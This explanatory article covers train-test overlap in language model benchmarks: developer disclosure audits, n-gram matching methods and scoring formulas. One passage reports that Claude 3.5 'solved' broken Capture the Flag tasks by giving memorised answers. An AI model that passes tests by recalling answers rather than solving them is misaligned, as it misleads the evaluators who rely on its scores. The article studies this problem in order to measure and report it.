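# Why AI developers do not report train-test overlap in a uniform way, and what a common protocol would need

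## What is train-test overlap, and why does a benchmark score need a statement about it?

Train-test overlap is how much of a test's material also appears in a language model's training data. A high score on a test may mean that the model can solve problems of that kind, or that it met these very problems in training, possibly with the answers attached. The score looks the same either way, so readers need a separate statement about overlap to interpret it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares a model that has seen the test to students who saw the problems and solutions before an exam, who may not have memorised the answers but will certainly do better than students who saw nothing. Statements about overlap are uncommon. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited 30 models, each from a different developer, for *Language model developers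 should report train-test overlap* and found enough public information about overlap for only nine.

### Test items, training corpora and n-grams

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A test item is one of those questions or tasks together with its reference answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the question "Why is the sky blue?" from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The item offers four explanations, and its reference answer is the letter of the correct one. Items in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, are far larger. The model receives a description of a bug in a public software project and the project's code from before the repair. The reference answer is a human programmer's repair, and the benchmark checks the model's own repair by running tests that the model never sees.

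The training corpus is all the text on which a developer trains a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection, much of it from the web. Next comes post-training, which usually includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Test items can appear in the data for any of these stages. OpenAI searched only GPT-4's pretraining data for them, reasoning that the post-training data was so much smaller that it was unlikely to contain any particular question.

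Most developers who check for overlap search for n-grams that a test item and the corpus share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens or words, and a token is the unit into which software splits text for a model, either a word or part of a word. "Why is the sky blue?" has five words and so contains three 3-grams: "why is the", "is the sky" and "the sky blue". A text of m words contains m − n + 1 n-grams. The choice of n matters because a short n-gram such as "is the sky" occurs in many documents that have nothing to do with MMLU, while a search for long ones will miss a copy in which somebody changed one word.

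### How test material gets into training data

Overlap was easier to control before developers began training on the open web. Zhang and colleagues recount that the designer of a benchmark then generally specified both a training split, from which every system learned, and a test split, on which researchers scored it. The splits could still overlap by mistake, but anyone who had both could compare them.

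Today one party chooses the training data and another writes the test. The benchmark's designers often publish the test, but the developer often keeps the training data private, so only the developer can compare the two. OpenAI withheld all detail about how it built GPT-4's dataset, citing competition and safety. More than three years later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the corpus as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. This description suggests that the corpus could include public test items, but it gives far too little detail for outsiders to check.

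Zhang and colleagues describe three ways test data can get into a training set. The simplest is scraping: researchers post benchmarks on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and a crawler collects those pages for the training corpus. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, cite an earlier analysis of C4, a web corpus used to train several language models, that found the test splits of several benchmarks, crawled from GitHub. This can also happen to developers who check for it. OpenAI found during its checks that portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, had accidentally been included in GPT-4's training set, and it left the benchmark out of its results.

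Overlap through shared source material is harder to avoid, because it can occur without anyone copying the benchmark. The reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, and nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia. Sainz and colleagues distinguish exposure to this raw text from exposure to the labels, which are the answers annotators added. They consider training on a test split's labels the most harmful kind of exposure, and say it completely invalidates the experiment.

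Sometimes, though, the source also contains the answers. SWE-bench Verified takes both its tasks and their repairs from public code repositories. OpenAI had one model question three others about the tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and reference repair verbatim, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change and quoted the programmer's comment above it, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair when given a snippet of the task description. These examples establish that each model had seen some of the tasks, but not how many, and OpenAI published no overlap percentage with them. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

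Test questions can also enter training data through testing itself. To evaluate a model that is available only as an online service, a researcher has to send it the questions, and the company may store them and train a later model on them. Sainz and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial incentive to study what users send and to retrain where the model performs poorly. The evidence that test questions enter training data this way is weaker. Sainz and colleagues show that ChatGPT could recreate parts of CoNLL-2003, an older benchmark for recognising names in text, but a scraped copy in the training data would explain that equally well. Only someone with access to the company's logs and training data could tell which explanation is right.

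### GPT-4 and the Codeforces problems

A well-known example from 2023 illustrates how overlap can affect a result. Codeforces is a website that hosts programming contests and keeps the old problems online. OpenAI ran GPT-4 on ten recent contests and reported 0% contamination. The software engineer Horace He then tested GPT-4 on easy Codeforces problems, and it solved all ten from before 2021 but none of ten recent ones.

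Ten problems on each side is a small sample, but if the two groups had been equally hard for the model, all ten successes would have landed on the older problems by chance only about once in 185,000 tries. The newer problems could simply have been harder, though Narayanan and Kapoor's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) gives some evidence against this. They tested problems from different times in 2021, and GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. Its training data ended that same month, and Codeforces is unlikely to have raised its standard in the same week. When given only a problem's title, the model could also supply a link to the contest it came from, with the round number off by one.

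OpenAI reported a Codeforces rating of 392 for GPT-4, below the fifth percentile of human competitors, although Zhang and colleagues write that it reported state-of-the-art performance. Narayanan and Kapoor note that memorised problems did not affect this result, because OpenAI had used recent ones. The reported 0% overlap was probably right for those ten contests, but it did not measure overlap with the thousands of older problems on the same site. Anyone who tried GPT-4 on those would have thought it a much better programmer. An overlap figure applies only to one model and one set of items, even when another set looks similar.

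*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) made the informal comparison systematic, using Codeforces and Project Euler problems from before and after the training cutoffs of GPT models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the open training corpus of the Olmo 3 model and found semantic duplicates (texts with the same content in different words) for 78% of the CodeForces benchmark.

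### Filtering, measuring and rescoring

A developer who wants to address all this can report three different things, and readers easily mistake one for another.

A developer can report that it removed text matching known benchmarks from its data before training. The LessWrong post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* discusses the unique markers that benchmark authors put in their files so that developers can find and remove them. According to the post, Dave Orr confirmed that Google does not filter on these markers and uses other methods. A commenter on the post, writing from direct knowledge of Gemini, explained that the filter targets text containing benchmark questions, whether or not a marker is present, and added that it was surely "not perfect". This is useful to know, but it doesn't show how much benchmark text the filter missed and left in the training data.

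A developer can report how much overlap it measured. For GPT-4, OpenAI reported overlap for about 0.6% of items on MMLU and 25% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. A reader can at least ask how OpenAI arrived at these figures (for MMLU, it checked 1,000 randomly chosen items), but they don't show whether the overlap affected the score.

For that, the developer has to rescore. It labels the overlapping items, removes them, and computes the score again on what is left, the clean subset. The estimated performance gain is then

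gain = score on the whole benchmark − score on the clean subset.

On HumanEval GPT-4 scored 67.0% overall and 65.58% on the clean subset, an estimated gain of 1.42 percentage points from an overlap of 25%. OpenAI published enough of these pairs for GPT-4 to show how loosely the amount of overlap and the gain are connected:

| Test | Overlapping items | Score, all items | Score, clean subset | Estimated gain (points) |
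|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 25% | 67.0% | 65.58% | 1.42 |
| DROP (reading comprehension; F1 score on a sample) | about 21% | 82.5 | 82.8 | −0.3 |
| LSAT, multiple choice | 39% | 76.00% | 83.61% | −7.61 |
| AP English Literature, multiple choice | 82% | 72.73% | 60.00% | 12.73 |
| GRE Writing | 100% | 66.67% | none left | not computable |

GPT-4's result on the LSAT, the law-school admission test, is unusual because it scored lower on the questions that overlapped (64%) than on those that did not (84%). Having seen a question presumably does no harm, so the likelier explanation is that the overlapping questions were harder to begin with, but rescoring cannot separate that difference from the effect of exposure. The large gain on AP English Literature is less alarming than it looks because 45 of the 55 questions overlapped, leaving only ten clean ones. GPT-4 answered six of those correctly,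 for a clean score of 60%, and one more right answer would have raised that score by ten points.

OpenAI concluded from the full set of exams that contamination had very little effect overall, since the differences were generally small and were positive about as often as negative. That conclusion depends on how accurately the search labeled questions as contaminated or clean. If the search misses a reworded copy of a question, that question stays in the clean subset, which raises the clean score and lowers the estimated gain from contamination. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that OpenAI's check for GPT-4 would have missed a copy with the names and numbers changed.

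### Why "overlap" is the better word

Much of the literature calls train-test overlap "contamination", a word that implies damage. Zhang and colleagues chose "overlap" partly because it is not always bad. When they searched The Pile, a large open training corpus, for text from various benchmarks, they found leaked MMLU questions. They also found harmless or ambiguous matches, such as a stock definition of a prime number that appears in HumanEval and the standard wording that begins LSAT questions. The LSAT wording suggests that the corpus contains LSAT questions or something like them, but it is far from proving that a model trained on it saw the answers.

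It helps to use "overlap" for matches that a search finds between training and test data, and "contamination" for overlap that gives the model an undue advantage. The neutral word also makes disclosure a little easier, because a developer can report 25% overlap without seeming to admit wrongdoing.

### What "2% overlap" can mean

An overlap percentage has no fixed meaning. Suppose two developers test their models on the same benchmark of 1,000 items, and each reports "2% overlap", or 20 items. Developer A searched only its pretraining data and counted an item if a single run of 13 words matched anywhere. Developer B searched the data from every training stage and counted an item only if matching runs covered at least 80% of it. B's model might have 150 overlapping items under A's method, while A's model might have three under B's, or more than 20 once its post-training data was searched.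 A third developer could write "2%" and mean the share of the benchmark's text, not of its items. All three statements would be honest, but a reader could not use them to rank the models. Zhang and colleagues found that overlap statistics can differ without a clear reason even between models from the same developer.

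## What do developers publish about overlap?

Most developers published nothing about overlap in 2024. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, 21 of the 30 models failed, and for 20 of those the explanation in the results table is just "No analysis". The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, where Google had published something about overlap but too little about its method. (The paper's text puts the failures at 23, which cannot be right if nine of the 30 passed.)

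### How the audit scored developers

Zhang and colleagues started from the developers on a public leaderboard of MMLU scores and added others they considered important. For each developer, they took the latest flagship model that had published benchmark results as of 1 September 2024. This sometimes excluded a newer model. For instance, they scored OpenAI on GPT-4 because GPT-4o had a system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and safeguards) but no paper. They left out companies such as Baidu that had published no results on public language benchmarks. They argue that developers should publish a statement about overlap for the benchmarks they choose to report, much as statisticians should publish a confidence interval with an estimate.

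Zhang and colleagues then gathered each developer's papers, technical reports and web pages, noted every public benchmark with a score, searched the documents for "contamination", "overlap" and "gram", and read the passages they found. They gave a developer a 1 if it had released its training data, since anyone can then search it, or if it had published an overlap number for its benchmarks that was specific enough to be meaningful and clearly described how it got the number. Other developers got a 0. A developer that had filtered benchmark text out of its data before training could count as having reported an overlap of zero. The researchers did not grade the developers' methods, which they call "inconsistent, opaque, and often not comprehensive".

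This is a minimum standard, so a 0 is more informative than a 1. A developer could get a 1 without publishing a single overlap percentage. Four models passed because their training data was open: EleutherAI's Pythia, AI2's OLMo, Together AI's RedPajama-INCITE and BigCode's StarCoder 2. Someone still has to search open data for overlap, as Spiesberger and colleagues later did for Olmo 3.

The other five passes went to OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Apple Intelligence. Apple's pass was based on filtering, so four of the 26 developers that had not opened their training data had measured overlap and published the result.

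Zhang and colleagues contacted every developer that had scored 0 and offered to publicise whatever it could add. Writer, Alibaba and Apple responded with something new, and without that request only six of the 24 developers would have passed, instead of nine. Writer ran a script supplied by Zhang and colleagues on its training data, and Alibaba added an analysis to its technical report. Apple only had to name the benchmarks that it had already filtered against.

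Apple's case affects how to read the failures, because "no analysis" means only that the developer had published none. Some of the 21 may well have had unpublished figures or filters. Google scored 0 even though it filters out text containing benchmark questions. Zhang and colleagues hope that public scoring will lead developers to disclose more of this work, as they believe it did with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring scorecard of how much developers disclose about their models.

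### How much the passing reports covered

Even the developers that passed on published analysis had usually covered only some of their benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmarks covered | Training data covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 6 of 8 | Pretraining |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 15 | Pretraining |
| Qwen2 (Alibaba) | 8 of 14 | Pretraining and post-training |
| Apple Intelligence (Apple) | 12 of 24, by filtering | Filtered before training |
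| Palmyra X V3 (Writer) | 27 searched, some overlap in 13 | Pretraining and instruction tuning |

Some of the gaps involve important benchmarks. Alibaba gave overlap results for MMLU, GSM8K and the main coding tests, but not for TheoremQA, LiveCodeBench or four tests of general and conversational ability. Meta's 15 benchmarks do not include MMLU, which both OpenAI and Alibaba covered. The implied zero for Apple covers only half its benchmarks. The 12 that Apple did not filter against include HumanEval, where OpenAI had found 25% overlap with GPT-4's training data, and MATH, a set of competition problems. When Zhang and colleagues searched another corpus, The Pile, for MATH problems, one of the matches looked like a leaked question.

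Writer's result is the most interesting of the five because Writer ran a search designed by outsiders over a long list of benchmarks. It found some overlap in 13 of 27. That count includes any benchmark with at least one match, and many of the 13 use text that a web-trained model would be trained on anyway. CivilComments comes from news sites, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum consist of news articles, and WikiFact comes from Wikipedia. One of the 27 benchmarks, The Pile, is itself a training corpus. Overlap with HumanEval, MATH and the programming benchmark APPS is more worrying in principle, since they are sets of problems with answers. But the APPS matches that Zhang and colleagues show from The Pile are stock phrases, such as the statement that the input begins with a single integer.

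One developer cannot establish a norm for the industry. But if about half the benchmarks show some overlap when a developer checks all of them, a developer that reports on only six or eight has left out a lot.

### Anthropic since the audit

Anthropic's reporting has changed noticeably since 2024, when it had published no overlap analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues give an example of the trouble a missing analysis can cause. Anthropic had described a "zero to one" advance on Capture the Flag tasks, security exercises in which the solver has to find a hidden string. The research group Transluce then found that Claude 3.5 "solved" broken tasks by giving memorised answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overlap contributed significantly to the advance. It may have, but success on broken tasks does not show how much of the whole result came from memory, which an overlap figure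 would have helped to settle.

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which contamination is a major theme of the capabilities chapter. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of notes on the card, Anthropic filtered its whole corpus for benchmark material. For images it compared perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that change little when an image is resized or recompressed. It accepted that some material would still get through, so it dealt with contamination separately for each benchmark.

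CharXiv is a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. Anthropic tested its models on the original questions and on altered versions that it had held back, and a companion page of notes, *Section 6*, gives the results. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered versions, and the other models also did slightly better on the altered versions. A model that relied on memory should have done worse on them, so this is decent evidence that memory did not matter much. It is not conclusive, because the altered questions may have been a little easier, which could hide a small benefit from having seen the originals.

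Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with images. It found a large fraction of the images in its training data, by way of textbooks and homework sites, and had difficulty constructing equally hard variants, so it left the benchmark out of the card. OpenAI had done much the same with BIG-bench in 2023. Leaving out a compromised score is reasonable, and Anthropic disclosed that overlap was high, but readers cannot compare "a large fraction" with another model's overlap.

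For SWE-bench, Anthropic had a Claude model rate how memorised each repair looked. Mythos Preview kept its lead at every cut-off for discarding repairs that looked memorised.

The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on contamination, and its remarks about overlap are scattered among the individual results. Anthropic does not mention benchmarks when it lists deduplication and classification among its data-cleaning methods.

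The frankest of these concerns ArXivMath, a set of 49 research-level mathematics problems taken from the abstracts of papers posted in June 2026. Mythos 5.1's knowledge cutoff is also June 2026. Anthropic writes that some of the abstracts may have entered the training data, that it has not verified this, and that it cannot rule out some contamination. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.33% without tools, against 86.73% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a lead of a little over two problems. An abstract is quite likely to state the result the question asks for, so three leaked abstracts could be enough to erase that lead. Checking for them would not have required much searching, since only text collected in June or later can contain them.

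For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Anthropic uses "contamination" to describe a different problem, which is that a model with web search may find the answers online during the test. Anthropic therefore blocks sites known to discuss the exam, has another Claude model review the transcripts, and marks an answer wrong if the model took it from such a site. These precautions are sensible, but they don't address questions the model saw in training. Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools, so any leaked answers behind that score could only have come from its training data.

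Some benchmark developers try to avoid overlap by writing new tasks. DeepSWE consists of 113 programming tasks written from scratch, which Anthropic says was done to avoid contamination. For other results, the card does not discuss overlap. Anthropic reports 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, and scores on two related benchmarks, without repeating the memorisation analysis from April.

A comment on overlap seems even more warranted for ProgramBench. The model receives a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write source code that behaves the same way, with no internet access. The programs include SQLite and FFmpeg, whose source code is public and widely copied, so a model trained on the web has very probably seen it. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6%. Anthropic explains that it dropped 34 of the 200 tasks because their tests were unreliable, but it does not say whether the original programs were in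 the training corpus.

Anthropic announced the successor models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two days later, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found no meaningful differences between its summary of training and those in earlier cards.

### OpenAI since the audit

The GPT-4 report gave overlap percentages and clean scores for each test. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on training has a single sentence on the data's sources and filtering. It describes the datasets as diverse and mentions a processing pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information. The section does not mention benchmarks, although a reader would look for them there first.

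The European Union's AI Act also requires OpenAI to describe its training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of data, and applies to later releases of the model. Readers cannot tell from the rough amount of web text in a corpus whether it contains a particular test question.

OpenAI is more specific about overlap in its own safety tests. To measure resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), it used attacker models to write adversarial prompts. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A week after releasing Astra, it also revised the card to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. OpenAI controls both the training data and these tests, so it can keep them separate and explain how, whereas for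 a public benchmark it would have to search its training data for overlap.

OpenAI relied on dates to address overlap in at least one capability test, ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. A model may have read about the older vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI also used an internal version built from vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release. This works only if the model's training data stops before the vulnerabilities became public. It also works only for a while, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, developers keep releasing models trained on more recent data, and a test that was new for one model may not be new for the next. This can happen quickly, as it did with ArXivMath.

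More basic details of the Astra results were also unclear to readers. OpenAI noted in its announcement that its scores were "the maximum at any effort" and gave further caveats for each metric in footnotes, Fortune (2026) reported. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations. Without that information, an overlap percentage would be hard to interpret, because a reader needs to know which items and which score it refers to.

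On the other hand, an overlap percentage would be unusually informative for a model this strong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Suppose that a model answers a share s of all items correctly, and that a share p of the items overlap with its training data. In the worst case every wrong answer falls on a clean item, which makes the clean score 1 − (1 − s)/(1 − p). The estimated performance gain then has an upper limit:

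gain ≤ (1 − s) × p/(1 − p).

If a model scores 98%, an overlap of 25% could raise the score by at most 0.7 percentage points, whereas an overlap of 90% could raise it by up to 18. If the search had labelled the items correctly, the developer could tell from the overlap percentage alone whether there was anything to worry about, without rescoring.

### Which disclosures can a reader compare?

The table below lists what Anthropic and OpenAI have published in 2026 about overlap for particular benchmarks. The audit's zeros for Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral are for their 2024 models and cannot be assumed to apply to their current ones.

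| Model | Benchmark | What the developer discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | CharXiv | 83.2% on original questions, 85.1% on altered ones |
| Claude Mythos Preview | MMMU-Pro | Large fraction of images in training data; no score given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | SWE-bench | Lead holds at every memorisation cut-off |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ArXivMath | Overlap possible, not verified |
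| Claude Fable 5.1 | DeepSWE | Tasks written from scratch |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Humanity's Last Exam | Precautions against finding answers online during the test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | SWE-bench Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal | Nothing stated alongside the scores |
| GPT-6 Astra | ExploitBench, internal version | Vulnerabilities from June to August 2026 |

No two of these rows can be compared as measures of overlap. None includes an overlap percentage, and where two developers take a similar approach, as with DeepSWE and the newer ExploitBench, they apply it to different tests. Several of the disclosures are more useful than a percentage for judging a single score. The altered CharXiv questions, for example, directly test whether memory helped the model. But none of the disclosures shows which of two models had seen more of a benchmark.

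The 2024 disclosures are closer to being comparable. The methods used for GPT-4 and Qwen2 still differed, although both developers covered MMLU and HumanEval, and Alibaba wrote that it had followed OpenAI in constructing a clean subset. OpenAI searched its pretraining data for short strings of characters sampled from each item, while Alibaba searched both pretraining and post-training data for runs of 13 tokens.

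Qwen2 and Palmyra X V3 are a better match. Alibaba and Writer both covered HumanEval and MATH, and both searched some post-training data as well as pretraining data. Alibaba looked for runs of 13 tokens, the same length used in the protocol that Zhang and colleagues describe for their script. The two companies did not plan this similarity. Zhang and colleagues chose 13 tokens because it was the most common choice among the developers they had surveyed. A reader would still have to use the version of Writer's statistics that counts an item after a single match, because Alibaba counted items that way, and check that the two companies had split and cleaned the text in the same way. Writer's instruction-tuning data may also be narrower than what Alibaba calls post-training.

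## How does each method decide that a test item was in the training data?

Alibaba and Writer both looked for runs of 13 tokens, but run length is only one of about nine choices a developer has to make. Others include how to clean the text, how closely two passages must match, how to turn matches into a score for each item, and what score counts as overlap. Most of these choices trade false positives against false negatives. A looser rule flags more items that merely share a stock phrase with the corpus, but leaves fewer real copies in the clean subset.

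### Units and normalisation

Search software compares short runs of text, which most developers measure in tokens. Thirteen tokens come to about ten English words, but the exact length depends on the tokeniser, the program that splits the text, and developers use different ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. The smallest has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens and the others have about 250,000. The smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so the team raised that model's context length in one training stage from 32,000 tokens to 40,000. At that ratio, a passage of 13 tokens for the larger models would be about 16 for the smallest.

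OpenAI avoided this problem for GPT-4 by counting characters, which does not depend on a tokeniser. It removed all spaces and symbols and looked for strings of 50 letters and digits, again about ten words.

Removing spaces and symbols is a form of normalisation, which means cleaning both texts before comparing them. Without it, a copy with different capitals or line breaks can look like a different text. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI lowercased the text and removed punctuation when it checked GPT-3, whereas Meta did not normalise the text for Llama 2 and instead allowed a few mismatched tokens.

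Cleaning also deletes information. OpenAI's cleaning for GPT-4 turns both "2 + 3" and "2 × 3" into "23". This hardly matters in prose, but in mathematics and code it could make two different problems look the same if the rest of the 50-character string also matches.

*MixtureVitae* (2025), the report on an open training dataset, describes heavier cleaning. Its developers removed common English words such as "the" and "is" before forming 13-grams, so that matches would depend on words that carry content. Zhang and colleagues explain their scores with the sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics". Removing a typical list of common words would cut its 12 words to the six in "fake example sentence showing compute metrics". At that rate, a 13-gram would span about 26 words of the original text. Two developers can therefore both report a 13-gram search when one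 of them needs a copied passage about twice as long to count a match.

MixtureVitae also removed boilerplate and exam instructions, then discarded every 13-gram that occurs in a benchmark's own training split. Developers may legitimately train on that split, so wording that it shares with the test split is weak evidence that the test leaked. However, the search can no longer find a question that accidentally appears in both splits.

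### Window size and inexact matches

A long window misses edited copies. Suppose a test question has 20 tokens and a web page contains all of it except the tenth token, which somebody changed. Every 13-gram in the question includes the tenth token, so a search for 13-grams finds no match. A search for 8-grams finds five matches, two before the change and three after it.

An item with fewer than 13 tokens contains no 13-grams, so a 13-gram search misses it even when the training data contains an exact copy. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for the whole item if the item had fewer than 50 characters. For GPT-3, it used n-gram lengths from 8 to 13, depending on the benchmark.

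Short windows, by contrast, match ordinary phrases, and even a 13-word window does not always prevent this. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) lists some 13-word runs that occur all over the web, including "a i only b ii only c iii only d ii and iii", which is a set of multiple-choice answer options without the punctuation. Microsoft compiled a list of common 13-grams and tried not to remove documents because of them. It also checked for 7-grams, so a document without a 13-gram match could still count as contaminated if enough 7-grams matched.

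Skipgram matching can find edited copies while keeping a long window. It tolerates a set number of differing tokens, called the skip budget, which was four for Llama 2. The version Singh and colleagues tested first looks for an exact run of at least n tokens, then extends it in both directions, skipping mismatches until it has used up the budget. This would catch a long question in which someone had changed a name and two numbers. But it still needs an exact run to start from. If n is eight and someone has changed every eighth token, the longest exact run is seven tokens, which is too short. The budget also covers only substitutions, so an inserted word can end the match.

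Alibaba dealt with edits differently when it filtered the training data for Qwen2. It computed the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of tokens that appear in both texts in the same order, with any number of other tokens in between. In the passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, Alibaba removed a training text t if, for some test text e,

LCS(t, e) ≥ 13 and LCS(t, e) ≥ 0.6 × min(|t|, |e|),

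where LCS is the length of that list and |t| and |e| are the lengths of the two texts. For a test question of 50 tokens and a longer training text, the list must have at least 30 tokens. Alibaba applied this condition on top of n-gram matching, so that one shared phrase would no longer be enough to remove a text.

The condition is less effective for long documents. Because the method does not penalize gaps between matching words, a document of many thousands of tokens will contain most of the ordinary words in a short question, in the right order, by chance. The method could still wrongly flag a long document that shares only a stock phrase with a test.

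### Rare matches, common matches and sampling

A developer may also consider how often a matching n-gram occurs in the corpus. A minimum count of ten, for example, ignores any n-gram that occurs fewer than ten times. Singh and colleagues tested minimum counts from 1 to 100. A developer might set a minimum because a model may learn little from text that appears once in a trillion tokens. However, Singh and colleagues found that a single copy of a test question was often enough to help.

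Some developers have ignored n-grams that are too common. Apple discarded a training document if it shared an n-gram of 4 to 13 tokens with a benchmark, unless the n-gram had reached a "common-usage" threshold of 1,000. Such an exemption is necessary for n-grams as short as four tokens, because almost every document contains one that also occurs in a test. Zhang and colleagues report that when OpenAI filtered the data for GPT-3, it ignored 13-grams that occurred more than ten times. This rule ignores a lot of boilerplate, but it also ignores a benchmark question that eleven websites have copied, so the filter is most likely to miss the questions that the model saw most often.

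Sampling reduces computation by checking only part of each item. For GPT-4, OpenAI chose three random 50-character strings from each item and counted the item as contaminated if any of them occurred in a training document. This search always finds a complete copy, but it finds a partial copy only if at least one of the three strings lies entirely within the copied passage.

Consider an item of 100 tokens, of which 40 consecutive tokens appear in the corpus. At about 3.5 letters to a token, the item has 350 characters and the copied passage 140. A 50-character string can start in 301 places, and from 91 of them, or about 30%, it lies wholly within the copied passage. If the three draws are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds the passage is

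1 − 0.7³ = 0.657,

or about 66%. With ten strings it would have been 97%. If a whole benchmark consisted of such items, OpenAI's method would report that about two-thirds of them overlapped, and a second run with new random strings would label a different two-thirds.

### Four ways to score an item

Once the search has found the matching n-grams, the developer has to combine them into a score for the item. Zhang and colleagues define three scores, and Singh and colleagues define two of the same ones and add the longest match. For an item of m tokens, which has m − n + 1 n-grams,

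binary overlap = 1 if at least one n-gram in the item occurs in the corpus, and otherwise 0;

n-gram share = matching n-grams / (m − n + 1);

token share = tokens that lie inside at least one matching n-gram / m;

longest match = tokens in the longest single matching run / m.

Zhang and colleagues call the n-gram share "Jaccard overlap", but it differs from the usual Jaccard index, which divides by the n-grams in the item and the corpus combined. With a corpus of trillions of tokens, that index would always be close to zero.

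For their example sentence, n is 3 and the corpus contains "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how". At least one n-gram matches, so binary overlap is 1. The sentence has 12 tokens, which form ten 3-grams. Three of these match, so the n-gram share is 3/10. "This is a" and "is a fake" together cover four tokens and "for showing how" covers another three, so the token share is 7/12.

The longest match is 4/12 if "this is a fake" occurs in the corpus as one run. If the corpus instead contains only "this is a" in one document and "is a fake" in another, the longest match is 3/12. The other three scores are the same either way. Singh and colleagues introduced the longest match because an item can have a high token share from unrelated scraps in different documents, even though the model was never trained on anything like the whole item.

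The table gives the scores for this sentence and three other items, all with n = 8. Two of the other items have 100 tokens each, 40 of which appear in the corpus. Those 40 tokens form a single run in one item and five separate runs of eight in the other. The third item is the 20-token question with one token changed.

| Score | Example sentence | One run of 40 in 100 | Five runs of 8 in 100 | 20 tokens, one changed |
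|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n-gram share | 30% | 35% | 5% | 38% |
| Token share | 58% | 40% | 40% | 95% |
| Longest match | 33% | 40% | 8% | 50% |

Token share cannot distinguish the two 100-token items, although 40 consecutive tokens are much better evidence of copying than five short phrases. The n-gram share can, because a run of 40 tokens contains 33 matching 8-grams and a run of eight contains only one. But small edits lower the n-gram share sharply, because one changed token prevents every n-gram that includes it from matching. This is why the nearly complete copy has an n-gram share of only 38%.

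### Where the threshold falls

Binary overlap counts a test item as overlapping if there is even one match, but the other scores require the developer to choose a threshold. For its 2022 model PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if more than 70% of the item's 8-grams matched. Zhang and colleagues use a rule similar to Meta's for Llama 2, calling a text "dirty" if its token share is at least 80%.

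Under a one-match rule, all four items in the table overlap with the training data. Under PaLM's 70% rule, all four are clean, even the question that the corpus contains in full except for one token. Under the 80% rule, only that question overlaps. But PaLM's rule can also flag an item that the 80% rule does not. If the corpus contained a single run of 75 tokens from a 100-token item, the n-gram share would be 73%, above PaLM's threshold, and the token share would be 75%, below the 80% threshold.

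A rule that flags an item after a single match is the most likely to flag items that were not in the training data, while a high threshold is the most likely to leave items that were partly in it in the clean subset. The same threshold may not suit every test. For Llama 3.1, Meta chose a separate threshold for each benchmark.

### Questions, answers and whole documents

A developer has to decide whether to search the training data for the question, the answer or both. Singh and colleagues joined the correct answer to the question and scored them as one text. This is simple, but a question is usually much longer than its answer, so the score is nearly the same whether or not the answer leaked too.

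Zhang and colleagues score the question and the reference answer separately. They report a "possible" overlap if any n-gram matches in either text, and a "likely" overlap only if both texts are dirty. The distinction is useful because a model that has seen only the question may have gained little. But the formula fails for answers shorter than 13 tokens, which contain no 13-gram and so always score zero. A trivia question with a one-word answer can therefore never be a likely overlap, even if the corpus contains the question and answer together.

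The scores above are shares of the test item, but some developers calculate a share of the training document instead, a difference that is easy to miss. *Infini-gram* (2024), which describes a language model built by counting n-grams, removed a training document if at least 80% of its 13-grams occurred in the evaluation data. Under this rule, a 2,000-token web page that includes a complete copy of a 150-token test question would stay in the training data, because the copy accounts for only 138 of the page's 1,988 13-grams, or 7%.

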